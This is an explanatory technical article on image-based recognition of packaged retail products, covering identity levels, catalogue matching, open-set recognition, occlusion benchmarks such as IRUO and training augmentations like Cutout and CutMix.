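# Recognising packaged products from images: partial occlusion, look-alikes and counterfeits

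## What it means to recognise a packaged product

Product recognition is the branch of computer vision that identifies packaged goods in photographs. Retailers use it at self-service checkouts and to audit their shelves, and the same techniques can help a pharmacist identify a box of tablets or a customs officer check a shipment. The central component is an image classifier, a program that takes a picture and returns a name, usually with a score for how well the name fits. Classifiers learn from large collections of labelled photographs, and they are mostly right when the picture is sharp and the package is familiar. They do worse when something blocks part of the package (as often happens in the field), when two packages are nearly identical, and when a fake copies the real product.

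Whether an answer is correct depends on the question. Suppose two cartons of soup from the same maker, A and B, have the same size, shape, colours and photograph of a steaming bowl. They differ only in the flavour printed on a strip across the front, which is "tomato" on A and "tomato and basil" on B. (Real cartons would also have different barcodes and ingredient lists, but this example ignores them.) If a system receives a photo of A and returns "carton B", the answer correctly identifies the object as soup and identifies its maker, but a till using that answer would charge for the wrong product.

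### Levels of identity

| Level | Question | Answer for one carton of A |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | What sort of thing is it? | A carton of soup |
| Brand | Under whose name does it sell? | The soup maker's |
| SKU | Which product does the shop order and charge for? | That maker's tomato soup in that size |
| Package version | Which edition of the packaging? | The one with the winter design |
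| Authenticity | Did the named maker really produce it? | Yes |
| Individual item | Which single carton is it? | The one with a particular serial number |

Most research works at the level of the stock-keeping unit (SKU), which is one product as a shop counts it, specific to brand, flavour, strength and size. *RP2K* (Peng, Xiao and Li, 2020) presents a collection of shelf photographs covering 2,388 SKUs, with each product also labelled by type, shape, brand, size and flavour. Two of the SKUs are 250 ml cans of Starbucks coffee, one latte and one matcha. A classifier that mistakes one for the other identifies the wrong product, even though it has the type, shape, brand and size right.

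Whether two packs count as the same product is decided by convention, which does not follow appearance. GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes, sets rules for when a brand owner must assign a new Global Trade Item Number (GTIN), the number that a barcode usually encodes. Its *GTIN Management Standard* (2023) requires a new number for a new flavour, any change in the declared contents, or a change of more than 20% in any dimension or in gross weight. A pack of nappies that goes from 14 to 12 therefore becomes a different product, even if the printed count is the only visible change. A box of tissues printed with holiday trees for two months remains the same product and keeps its number, although the case and the pallet need new ones.

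GS1 has a further category, the consumer product variant, for changes too small to need a new number. GS1's *Consumer Product Variant in GDSN Implementation Guideline* (2025) covers variations that hardly matter to the supply chain but may matter to a buyer, such as a minor recipe change, an added language on the label, or a move of production to another site, which may barely show on the package.

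Identifying a product does not establish that it is authentic, because a good fake carries the same name and number as the product it imitates. Supply chains add a serial number to the GTIN to identify a single unit. Walmart's *Key concepts and glossary* distinguishes this from a GTIN with a lot number, which identifies a batch. Two cartons from the same production line look alike, so a camera can tell them apart only by reading their serial numbers.

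### From photograph to name

The usual system works in steps. In the version that Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin built at Walmart (*Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap*, 2026), someone photographs a whole section of shelving. A detector, a model that finds objects without naming them, draws a box around each package, and the software cuts out each box as a separate picture, called a crop. Because one photograph shows the whole section, the crops are often small, blurred, tilted or partly covered, and the small print is frequently unreadable.

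How the detector outlines a product affects every later step. An upright rectangle around a tilted carton also includes parts of the neighbouring products. For *Unitail*, a set of benchmarks for retail images, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore had annotators mark the four corners of each package's front face, so that software could straighten the crop before any comparison.

The crop then needs a name, and there are two common ways to give it one. In the older approach the designer fixes a list of products in advance, and the network has one output for each. Peng and colleagues' classifiers had 2,388. Every output produces a raw score, $z_i$ for product $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

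$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the list held only carton A, carton B and a tin of beans, and the raw scores were 3, 1 and 0, the shares would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. These shares only divide up the products on the list, even though they look like probabilities. A photo of a shoe would also produce three shares adding up to 100%.

In the newer approach the network produces no product name. It turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. The same network has already turned every catalogue image, a clean reference photograph of each product, into an embedding of its own, and the system returns the product whose catalogue image lies nearest. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

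$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a shelf photo has the embedding (3, 4), the catalogue image of a soup carton has (4, 3), and that of a bottle of bleach has (5, 0). All three have length 5. The cosine similarity between the photo and the carton is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and between the photo and the bleach it is (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.60, so the system identifies the product as the soup carton. Doubling the carton's embedding to (8, 6) would not change its similarity to the photo. The highest possible similarity is 1, for two embeddings that point in the same direction.

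The catalogue can consist of text instead of pictures. Maminta and Atienza (2026), in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models*, matched photos against 409 short written descriptions of groceries. They used vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can place both in one embedding space. In one case, the embeddings of several soups in red cans fell within a cone of about 4 degrees. Two directions 4 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.998, which leaves very little difference to tell them apart by.

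### Counting right answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the system's first answer is right. Recall@K is the share for which the right answer is among the first K. With one correct product per photo, Recall@1 equals top-1 accuracy, and the "top-5 accuracy" reported in some papers is Recall@5.

Recall@1 and Recall@5 can differ widely. The best of the 190 models that Maminta and Atienza compared had a Recall@1 of 77.0% and a Recall@5 of 94.5%, so for 17.5% of photos the right product was among the model's top five results but not first. One of these photos showed a red can of chicken corn chowder, which the model ranked second, behind chicken and dumplings, also in a red can. Recall@5 is the relevant measure if a shop assistant can pick from five suggestions on a screen, but an unattended till has to charge for a single product, so Recall@1 matters there.

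Neither figure means much unless the reader knows which products were candidates, because adding products to the list can lower the correct product's rank but never raise it. Zhang and colleagues searched among 2,155 products, while they say a hypermarket chain has millions of active SKUs. An overall average can also hide differences between categories. Peng and colleagues' basic classifier, a standard network called ResNet-34, reached 95.18% top-1 accuracy overall, but 97.96% on seasonings, which made up about two fifths of the photos, and only 76.99% on liquors.

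### Why shops moved to catalogue matching

A classifier with fixed outputs cannot recognise a new product until someone photographs it, labels the photos and retrains the network. Peng and colleagues had about 160 images per SKU, from photographs taken in 500 stores across ten cities, and accuracy still fell for the products with the fewest images. Govindappa (2026), in *Visual Product Search Benchmark*, describes the same difficulty from the perspective of nyris, a company that sells image search. The catalogues change constantly and contain thousands to millions of products, some with many pictures and some with hardly any. With catalogue matching, a new product can be added by storing one more embedding in the database, without retraining the network.

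Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network can match products absent from its training data. They first trained a network on 196,531 in-store photographs, and it reached 80.73% top-1 and 94.70% top-5 accuracy on 5,043 shelf crops. When they retrained it with every test product removed, top-1 accuracy fell only to 80.23%. This is good evidence that the network can recognise new products, although these products came from the same company's in-house collection of shelf photographs. Retail training is still necessary, because the same kind of network, as its developers released it, reached only 53.83% without it.

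The 80.73% and the 95.18% from fixed classes come from tests on different products and photographs, so the gap of about fourteen points does not show how much accuracy shops gave up for convenience. Peng and colleagues' annotators removed heavily covered packages, and the test photos were a tenth of the collection that also supplied the training photos. Even so, Peng and colleagues considered 95% too low for a shop, where a small error can mean a large difference in price. Catalogue matching is also limited by the quality of its reference pictures, and the Walmart catalogue had missing front views and images filed under the wrong product.

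### Closed and open sets

In closed-set recognition every input belongs to one of the known classes. In open-set recognition some inputs belong to none, and the right answer to those is "unknown". The literature uses the second term loosely. Zhang and colleagues call their task open-set because the catalogue can grow without retraining, yet their rule for answering is

$$\text{answer} = \underset{x \in X}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \text{Dist}\big(\text{photo},\ \text{catalogue image of } x\big)$$

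that is, the product $x$ in the catalogue $X$ with the smallest distance to the photo. Something always has the smallest distance. A box that the shop has never sold comes back under the name of its nearest neighbour on the list.

Govindappa uses "closed" and "open" in yet another sense, to describe the collection being searched. A closed gallery holds only images of relevant products, while an open one also includes many unrelated images, as in the ILIAS benchmark with its 504,715 gallery images. The unrelated images make the search harder, but every query still has a correct match in the gallery, so the test doesn't measure whether a system can recognise that there is no match.

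The simplest way to make a matcher open-set in the strict sense is to have it return "unknown" when the best similarity falls below a threshold, say 0.90. In the two-number example, the soup carton would pass at 0.96. If the carton were missing from the catalogue, the best match would be the bleach at 0.60, which would fail. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 0.85, but only to discard poor photographs during training. A threshold is much better at rejecting objects unlike anything in the catalogue than at rejecting look-alikes. If the catalogue contains carton A but not carton B, a photo of B will match A almost perfectly and pass.

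### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is how often a system is right on a given set of photographs. When the photographs get worse, they lose information, and some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. An ideal guesser, who uses all the information in each photograph, would still be less accurate on the damaged photographs than on the clean ones. A system is robust to a kind of damage if its accuracy drops by no more than the ideal guesser's would. Any further drop is a fault of the system.

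Suppose a shelf holds equal numbers of cartons A and B, which differ only in the flavour strip. If a shopper's hand covers the photograph of a bowl that appears on both, it hides nothing that distinguishes them, so the forced loss of accuracy is zero. If a classifier's accuracy still drops from 96% to 80%, the classifier is responsible for all 16 points. If the hand covers the flavour strip instead, even an ideal classifier can average only 50%.

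Real photographs rarely allow such a clean calculation, but in some cases it is fairly clear whether the image holds enough information to identify the product. One of the failures that Zhang and colleagues show is a crop so blurred that no distinguishing feature remains, and no method could have named that product with confidence. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, added noise designed to mislead their classifier, changing each pixel by no more than 4 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to zero even though the package was as legible as before, so none of the loss was due to missing information.

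They then tried the standard defence, which is to train on such doctored images. The retrained network scored 40.14% on clean photos and 12.35% on doctored ones. Its accuracy fell by about 28 points, compared with 95 for the original, but it was too inaccurate for any shop to use. The drop in accuracy is not enough to judge a network by, because even a program that gave the same answer to every photo would show no drop.

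Under ordinary conditions, ranking systems by accuracy can also give a different order from ranking them by how much their accuracy drops. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on shelf images from one group of stores, then tested them on images from those stores and from others with different cameras, angles and products. They used mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 100 how completely and exactly a detector outlines the objects. Every detector did worse in the unfamiliar stores. FCENet, the least accurate in the familiar stores, fell from 36.8 to 27.9, while the much more accurate RSDet fell further, from 51.4 to 41.4. The new pictures may simply have been harder, so it is unknown how much of either drop was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues ranked the detectors by the geometric mean of the two scores, which penalises those that do well in familiar stores and badly elsewhere.

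## Partial occlusion and how it is tested

A package is partially occluded when something else hides part of it from the camera. In a shop, that may be a hand, a price ticket, the wire of a basket or the next package along. Photographs can also lose information about the package in other ways. If the package runs off the edge of the frame, a wider shot would recover the rest. If its front faces the wall, nothing covers the package, but the photograph shows the wrong side. Glare whites out the print without anything blocking the view, and it often shifts when the camera moves. Blur weakens detail across the whole picture rather than removing a particular region.

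Occlusion differs from these because it puts a foreign object into the picture. A hand has its own colours and edges, and a neighbouring package has its own brand name. A classifier therefore lacks some of the evidence it needs and may also use the occluder as evidence. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026), a study of recognising car models behind foliage, smoke and rubble, treats the missing evidence and the misleading evidence as separate causes of failure.

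### Area and evidence

The usual way to grade occlusion is by area. *Beyond the Visible* (2025), a test of how well AI models perceive occlusion, defines an object's occlusion rate as

$$\text{occlusion rate} = \frac{\text{hidden pixels of the object}}{\text{pixels the whole object would fill}}$$

If a carton would fill 20,000 pixels and a hand hides 5,000 of them, the occlusion rate is 25% of the product's area. Other tests, including the one by Gijzen and colleagues, measure the hidden area as a share of the whole picture. In a photograph of 100,000 pixels, the same hand would count as 5%, so percentages from different tests are not interchangeable.

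Neither percentage measures how much useful evidence has gone. Suppose the front of soup carton A measures 10 by 20 cm, and a sticker of 2 by 3 cm lands exactly on the word "tomato". It covers 3% of the front. On another carton of A, a large hand covers 100 square centimetres of blank card, which is half the front. For an ideal guesser choosing between equal numbers of cartons A and B, accuracy is 100% with a clear photograph and 50% with none. The sticker brings it down to 50%, while the hand leaves it at 100%. One way to express this is

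$$\text{evidence lost} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clear}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{covered}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{clear}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{no picture}}}$$

which gives (100 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 100% for the sticker and (100 − 100) / (100 − 50) = 0% for the hand. The result also depends on the question. If a shop only wants to know who made the soup, the sticker costs nothing either.

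Nearly all tests grade occlusion by the area hidden, because software can count pixels but nobody can work out how well an ideal guesser would do on real photographs. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a benchmark of 2,000 robot tasks, comes closer to grading occlusion by the evidence hidden. It records how much of the target is hidden and whether the target is the object the robot has to grasp, the place where the object has to go, or both. These categories refer to whole objects, whereas a retail equivalent would have to record which panel, or even which line of print, is hidden.

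### Real occluders and pasted ones

A tester can collect photographs of products partly hidden by other objects, or take clear photographs and cover part of each product digitally. Real occlusion includes the shadows, clutter and odd shapes that a deployed system will meet. However, someone has to judge how much of each product is hidden, usually in broad levels, and there is seldom a matching photograph without the occluder. With digital occlusion, the tester knows exactly how much is covered and can use the same photograph with and without the cover, so any drop in accuracy must come from the cover. However, results obtained with grey boxes may not hold for real occluders such as hands.

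In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), a benchmark with both real and artificial occlusion. The real part has about 88,000 pictures in 23 classes, cropped from the frames of an existing video collection. It has three levels of occlusion: none, up to half of the object hidden, and more than half hidden. The researchers split the material by video, about 70% for training and 30% for testing, so that no individual object appears in both.

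The artificially occluded images are the unoccluded pictures with black, white, random-noise or zebra-print boxes pasted on, or objects cut from other photographs. The software placed each box at random, with sides averaging half the picture's width, and discarded boxes that covered less than 5% or more than 95% of the picture. It resized the pasted objects to a quarter of the picture's area and put them near the middle.

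### What IRUO found

Kassaw and colleagues compared fourteen combinations of network and training method. Some were convolutional networks, which build a description of a picture from small neighbouring areas. Others were transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare each patch with others. One, CompositionalNet, was designed specifically for occlusion. All had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers then fine-tuned them (continued their training) on only IRUO's unoccluded pictures. Earlier research had suggested that training on occluded pictures did not help.

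They also used people to estimate how well an ideal guesser would do. Twenty observers each classified 200 pictures from a subset of 552. The subset had eight pictures per class at each level and left out blurred and very small ones. Observers answered a series of questions, such as whether the picture showed an animal, until they reached one of the 23 classes. About seven people saw each picture. The researchers dropped the two observers who did worst compared with others on the same pictures, which raises the human average a little.

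The table gives the share of right answers on that subset. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.

| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 14.7 |
| Swin-B with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 16.8 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% | 17.4 |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 84.2% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 11.9 |
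| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 17.9 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 20.1 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 23.9 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 6.0 |

The best network scored within three points of people at every occlusion level. That gap is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, since with 184 pictures per level, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because people and networks saw the same pictures. CompositionalNet did worst under severe occlusion. It had earlier succeeded on a less varied collection of vehicles, and Kassaw and colleagues suspect that IRUO's greater variety explains the difference.

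People are only a stand-in for the ideal guesser. They are a reasonable stand-in here because they know what a parrot looks like. A shopper who has never seen two near-identical medicine boxes side by side would be a poor one, so comparing a network with people on packages could make a mediocre network look robust.

Occlusion is hard to isolate in real photographs. On the full test set of about 26,400 pictures, Swin-B with Mixup fell from 89.4% to 59.7%, a drop of 29.7 points. On the subset, which excludes blurred and tiny pictures, the drop was 16.8 points. A good part of the drop attributed to occlusion on the full set therefore seems to come from small or blurred pictures, though the two figures are not perfectly comparable because the subset also balances the classes.

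### Whether pasted boxes can replace real occluders

Kassaw and colleagues tested whether artificial occlusion ranks networks in the same order as real occlusion. They ranked the fourteen entries six times at each level, once with real occluders and once with each of the five artificial kinds, and applied the Friedman test, a standard statistical check on whether several rankings agree more than chance would produce. With $n$ rankings of $k$ entries, and $\bar r_j$ as the average rank of entry $j$, the statistic is

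$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar r_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

Six identical rankings of fourteen entries would give $Q = n(k-1) = 78$. The actual values were 71.0 for objects up to half hidden and 65.5 for objects more than half hidden, both far above what random rankings would produce. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for determining which of two networks is better.

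That is a fair reading for large differences between networks, but five of the six rankings come from pasted occluders, so $Q$ could be high mainly because those five resemble one another. For most entries, the ranking under real occlusion did match the others closely. The exception was ViT-B, which ranked eighth with real objects up to half hidden and last with every kind of pasted occluder.

Absolute scores on pasted occluders do not carry over to real ones. With up to half of the object hidden, Swin-B with Mixup scored 76.0% behind real occluders and between 86.3% and 88.2% behind pasted ones, compared with 89.4% on clear pictures. A shop that tested only with pasted occluders would expect to lose one to three points and might lose thirteen. Part of the difference probably comes from the small and blurred pictures, and part from variation in how much is hidden within each broad occlusion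 level. Some real occluders are also of the same class as the object, such as one cat in front of another, and IRUO does not separate those cases. They are common on shelves, where a carton usually stands behind another of the same soup or a very similar one.

With more than half of the object covered, DeiT scored 74.8% when the covering boxes were black and 35.9% when they had a zebra print, while Swin-B hardly changed (78.5% and 76.2%). Zebra is one of IRUO's 23 classes, so some networks were quite possibly classifying the occluder instead of the object, much as a shelf system might identify the brand of the package in front.

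### Occluders full of holes

A fence or leaves can cover as much of an object as a solid board while leaving small parts visible all over it. Kassaw and colleagues call this diffuse occlusion, and define diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluding. A solid board therefore scores near zero, and scattered single pixels score high.

Two experiments each used 250 pictures and five new observers. The first compared solid grey boxes with grids and slanted lines at matched levels of coverage, up to 70–90%. Swin nearly matched people at the higher levels with solid boxes, but the gap was much larger with grids and lines, by about nine points at the highest level.

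In the second experiment, Kassaw and colleagues covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the picture with a regular pattern of small squares and varied the size of the squares from 1 to 16 pixels. Squares of 4 pixels or less hurt Swin more, relative to people, than squares of 8 or more. They attribute this to the way Swin cuts a picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. If squares 16 pixels wide cover half of the picture and line up with the patches, half of the patches remain completely clear. A chequerboard of single pixels also covers half of the picture, but it covers eight of the sixteen pixels in every patch. Maps of the patches used by a related network, ViT-B, are consistent with this explanation. They show that the network relied mainly on the uncovered parts when the squares were large, and much less so when they were small.

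Wire baskets and netting in shops are worth testing separately, because even when they cover little of a package, they may impair recognition more than a hand covering the same area. *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, 2025) reports an addition to transformers that filters out some of this pattern and improves on the unmodified network.

### Does better ordinary accuracy bring better accuracy under occlusion?

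Kassaw and colleagues draw a conclusion from these results that, if correct, would make special work on occlusion largely unnecessary.

1. As occlusion increases, every network loses accuracy at about the same rate.
2. The order of the networks therefore stays much the same, and those that do best on clear pictures also do best on covered ones.
3. So none of the networks has an advantage peculiar to occlusion.
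4. So one can improve accuracy on covered pictures by improving it on clear ones.

The claim of equal losses holds up well on the full test set, where all fourteen entries lost between 28.8 and 34.6 points from no occlusion to severe occlusion. The losses were less equal as a share of each entry's accuracy without occlusion. CompositionalNet lost more than half of its correct answers, and Swin-B with Mixup lost a third.

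ViT-B's results are too erratic to be strong evidence for or against the claim. On the smaller subset, they seem to refute it. ViT-B fell only from 67.4% on clear pictures to 61.4% under severe occlusion, which moved it from last place to eighth of fourteen, ahead of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But on the full test set it fell from 80.0% to 47.7%, an ordinary drop. Its scores on clear pictures differed by more than twelve points between the two sets, while no other entry's differed by as much as five. ViT-B also did far worse than VGG-16 when white boxes covered up to half of the object (41.1% against 70.6%), despite being better on clear pictures, so its results do at least show that accuracy on clear pictures can mislead.

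The last step is the weakest because it rests on a comparison of fourteen finished networks. Those that are more accurate on clear pictures tend to be more accurate on covered ones too, perhaps because they have a better design or better pretraining on ImageNet. A change that raises one network's accuracy on clear pictures may not raise its accuracy on covered ones. Kassaw and colleagues warn that the pattern is an observation and may not be general.

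Packages give a particular reason to doubt this. IRUO's classes are mostly animals, with a few others such as people and aeroplanes, and an animal's identifying features are spread over its whole body. A tiger has stripes from its neck to its tail, so a network that recognises tigers well can usually do so from half of one. Cartons A and B, however, differ in only one strip. A network could gain a great deal of ordinary accuracy by learning to use that strip, but it would lose all of that gain when a hand covered the strip.

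### Newer tests

The journal version of Kassaw and colleagues' study appeared in March 2026, but the newest networks it covers date from 2021. More recent tests cover the vision-language models that have since come into wide use. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests models from four families on multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 49 kinds of image damage. Three of these are occlusion: a block in the centre, blocks at random places, and a grid. The random blocks cover 5%, 15% or 25% of the picture at the three severity levels. The settings range from 0.1 to 0.5 for the centre block and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the grid.

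Occlusion moderately lowered scores on MMBench, the more visual of the two question sets. At the lowest level, random blocks lowered the scores of two Qwen3-VL models by 1.2 points each, and the grid lowered InternVL3.5-8B's score by 2.8. The largest centre block lowered Molmo2-4B's score by 9.0 points, the largest drop from occlusion in Saxena and colleagues' lists of the most harmful kinds of damage for each model. The same model lost 33.1 points when they enlarged the picture by interpolation at the strongest setting. Across the nine models in the main comparison, the drop from this enlargement ranged from 26.3 to 33.9 points.

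Saxena and colleagues also use a version of the "evidence lost" formula above, with the model's own accuracy in place of an ideal guesser's. They divide the drop in accuracy by the model's visual gain, which is its accuracy with the picture minus its accuracy without it. Molmo2-4B's visual gain was 43.6 points and the largest centre block lowered its accuracy by 9.0 points, so the block removed about 21% of what the picture had contributed. A block in the middle of a street scene often leaves the answer to a question visible, and the model has a list of options to choose from. But the same block on a medicine box might well hide the strength of the tablets.

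Two of the findings bear on IRUO. First, at the lowest level on MMBench, the grid was among the five most harmful kinds of damage for five of the nine models, while the centre block was among them for none. This fits the earlier results on occluders full of holes, although the grid and the block may not have covered exactly the same area, even with the same settings. Second, the order of the models under occlusion was close to their order on clear pictures. The two most accurate models and the three least accurate kept their places, while the four in between, which were within 0.7 points of one another on clear pictures, changed order. Qwen3-VL-30B made about 63% as many errors as Gemma-3-12B on clear pictures and 64.5% as many under occlusion.

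So ordinary accuracy still predicts which of several models will cope better with occlusion. There is less support for the claim that raising a model's ordinary accuracy will make it cope better. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, on 18 classes of vehicle with five types of occlusion. Fine-tuning on the vehicles raised accuracy on clear pictures but reduced robustness to occlusion, most of all when the researchers adjusted only the final layers that choose the class. A shop that fine-tunes a general model on clean catalogue images could face the same trade-off. The study also found transformers more robust than convolutional networks when the occlusion was scattered in pieces, in line with IRUO.

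Gijzen and colleagues built a test that is closer to package recognition in one respect, because its 196 classes are all cars and many differ only in detail. They covered up to 90% of the picture with irregular shapes, filled with either plain grey or cut-outs of real foliage, smoke or rubble. They plotted accuracy against the share covered and compared networks by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing a single level of occlusion. Foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than smoke, and all three reduced it more than plain grey of the same shape. Since the covered area was equal, the extra loss must come from distraction. Maps of the network's attention showed it shifting from the car to the leaves or rubble. Tests with plain boxes therefore measure mainly the loss of information, and they may understate how much a neighbouring package covered in bright print reduces accuracy.

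Colour can have the opposite effect. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, drew horizontal lines over about a quarter of 80 objects, in colours that blended with either the object or the background. Older convolutional networks did significantly better with these lines than with black ones. Colour made little difference for transformers or for recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt. This is a conference abstract without detailed figures, but it suggests that black occluders exaggerate the advantage of newer networks over older ones, and that the gap between convolutional networks and transformers in IRUO is partly a gap between old and recent designs.

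A model that recognises partly covered objects fairly well may still be poor at detecting that they are covered. *Beyond the Visible* tested 22 models that take both pictures and text, as well as people, on questions such as whether one object partly hides another and what share is hidden. Most of the models tended to report a hidden part only when the evidence was overwhelming, got worse at inferring the whole object as more of it was hidden, and had difficulty estimating quantities. A till therefore cannot rely on such a model's answer about whether enough of the package is visible.

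### Hands at the checkout

The best-known tests with real groceries and hands come from the AI City Challenge, an annual computer-vision competition that added a retail checkout track in 2022. *The 6th AI City Challenge* (Naphade, 2022) describes the task as identifying and counting products that may look very similar or be partly hidden by hands. Entrants trained only on synthetic images, but the test used real video. According to *VISTA* (2022), the report of the third-placed team, the video shows a customer holding items above a checkout tray. That team first separated the products from the hands, then classified the products with a transformer.

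*A Region-Based Deep Learning Approach to Automated Retail Checkout* (2022) reproduces the final ranking for 2022, in which the winner scored a perfect 1.0000 and the next three teams scored 0.4783, 0.4545 and 0.4400. These scores don't show how many errors happened because a hand covered a product, since they also reflect other difficulties, including the change from synthetic to real pictures, confusion between similar products, and items counted twice. In the following year's contest, Vats (2023), in *Enhancing Retail Checkout Through Video Inpainting YOLOv8 Detection and DeepSort*, took fourth place with an F1 score of 0.8177. (F1 combines the share of reported products that are right with the share of actual products that the system reports, and ranges from 0 to 1.) Vats also names occlusion as one of several difficulties.

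These scores also measure an easier task than recognising products from one photograph. *Training with Product Digital Twins for AutoRetail Checkout* (2023) describes a typical system, which detects and classifies the products in the video, links each product's appearances across frames, and counts each linked series once, at the moment when its confidence is highest. If fingers cover the flavour name for half a second and then move, the system can use the later frames, which a system with only one photograph of a shelf does not have.

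## Methods for coping with covered parts

When a hand covers part of a carton, it also distorts a convolutional network's description of nearby parts that are in plain view. Each layer of the network computes features, which are numbers that each describe a small area of the layer below, so a feature in a late layer depends on a large area of the photograph. Near the hand, these late features mix information from the hand, the carton and the edge between them.

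*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment which shows that missing information may cause little of the difficulty in recognising partly covered objects. The researchers shrank ImageNet pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and placed each in a corner of a black frame 224 pixels wide. Nothing covered the object, yet ResNet-50, a convolutional network, named only 5.4% of the pictures correctly. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, named 62.9% correctly, so at least that many pictures still held enough information to be recognised. Most of ResNet-50's failures must therefore have come from the unfamiliar layout.

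In the other experiment, they set some of ResNet-50's features to zero at different depths. Deleting a quarter of the features that enter the first of its four main blocks cut accuracy to 0.14%. Deleting three quarters of them just before the final averaging left it at 73.57%. The network can manage without much of its late evidence, but the later layers process an early gap as if it were part of the picture. (Scattered zeros are harsher than a hand, which leaves whole regions intact.)

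A network may also rely too heavily on one region. If every training photo shows the whole package, the network can get them all right from the logo alone, without learning the shape of the cap or the colour of the base. It then fails when a thumb covers the logo, even if the rest of the package would have been enough to identify the product.

### Hiding parts of the training pictures

The simplest remedy is to cover parts of the training pictures. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced Cutout, which blanks out a randomly placed square in each training picture and leaves the label unchanged. According to Roboflow (2026), a company that sells computer-vision tools, DeVries and Taylor first tried deleting the features that responded most strongly, then found that random squares worked just as well. Random erasing is similar,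 but uses a rectangle of random size and shape filled with noise. With either method, a network that has learned only the logo gets some training pictures wrong when the logo is covered, and training then adjusts it to use other parts as well.

Blank pixels teach the network nothing, however, and a square of 112 by 112 pixels removes a quarter of a picture 224 pixels wide. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, therefore filled the hole with the same region of another training picture. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two pictures and $y_A$ and $y_B$ their labels, the new picture and its label are

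$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the first picture stays and 0 inside the box, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The software draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1 and makes the box $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times the picture's width and height, so the box fills a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the box is half as wide and half as high as the picture. When a quarter of a bleach bottle picture is pasted onto a soup carton picture, the label becomes 75% soup and 25% bleach.

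On ordinary, clear ImageNet pictures, Yun and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.68% without either method, 22.93% with Cutout and 21.40% with CutMix. The evidence is less consistent for partly hidden objects, where both CutMix and Mixup gave mixed results in IRUO.

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, found larger gains on vehicles behind real occluders. Trained on clear pictures, VGG-16, an older convolutional network, recognised 63.0% of vehicles that were 60–80% hidden. Cutout raised this to 75.3%. Their own CutPaste, which covers the training pictures with patterned boxes and cut-out objects, raised it to 80.8%. With 20–40% hidden, the three figures were 88.7%, 90.9% and 92.3%. Neither method reduced accuracy on clear pictures. Varied occluders seem to work better than blank squares, but there were only 73 test pictures at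 the 60–80% level, so CutPaste's advantage over Cutout there is four vehicles.

Covering parts of the training pictures can also do harm with cartons A and B. If Cutout blanks the flavour strip on a picture of A, the result looks exactly like a picture of B with its strip blanked, but it is still labelled A with full certainty. If there are plenty of photographs, split equally between A and B, the conflicting labels balance out and the network correctly learns to give each carton 50% when the strip is missing. But with only a handful of photographs per product, the network can instead fit the labels by memorising incidental details, such as the darker shelf behind A, and then answer confidently when the visible parts of the carton can't distinguish A from B.

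This need not be rare. Suppose the strip is 56 pixels wide and 16 high, near the middle of a 224 × 224 pixel picture, and the software centres a 112 × 112 pixel square at a random point. The square covers the whole strip if its centre falls within a region of 56 by 96 pixels, which happens 10.7% of the time (56 × 96 / 224²). A shop that knew where the strip was could change the label to "A or B" in those cases, or keep the square away from the strip.

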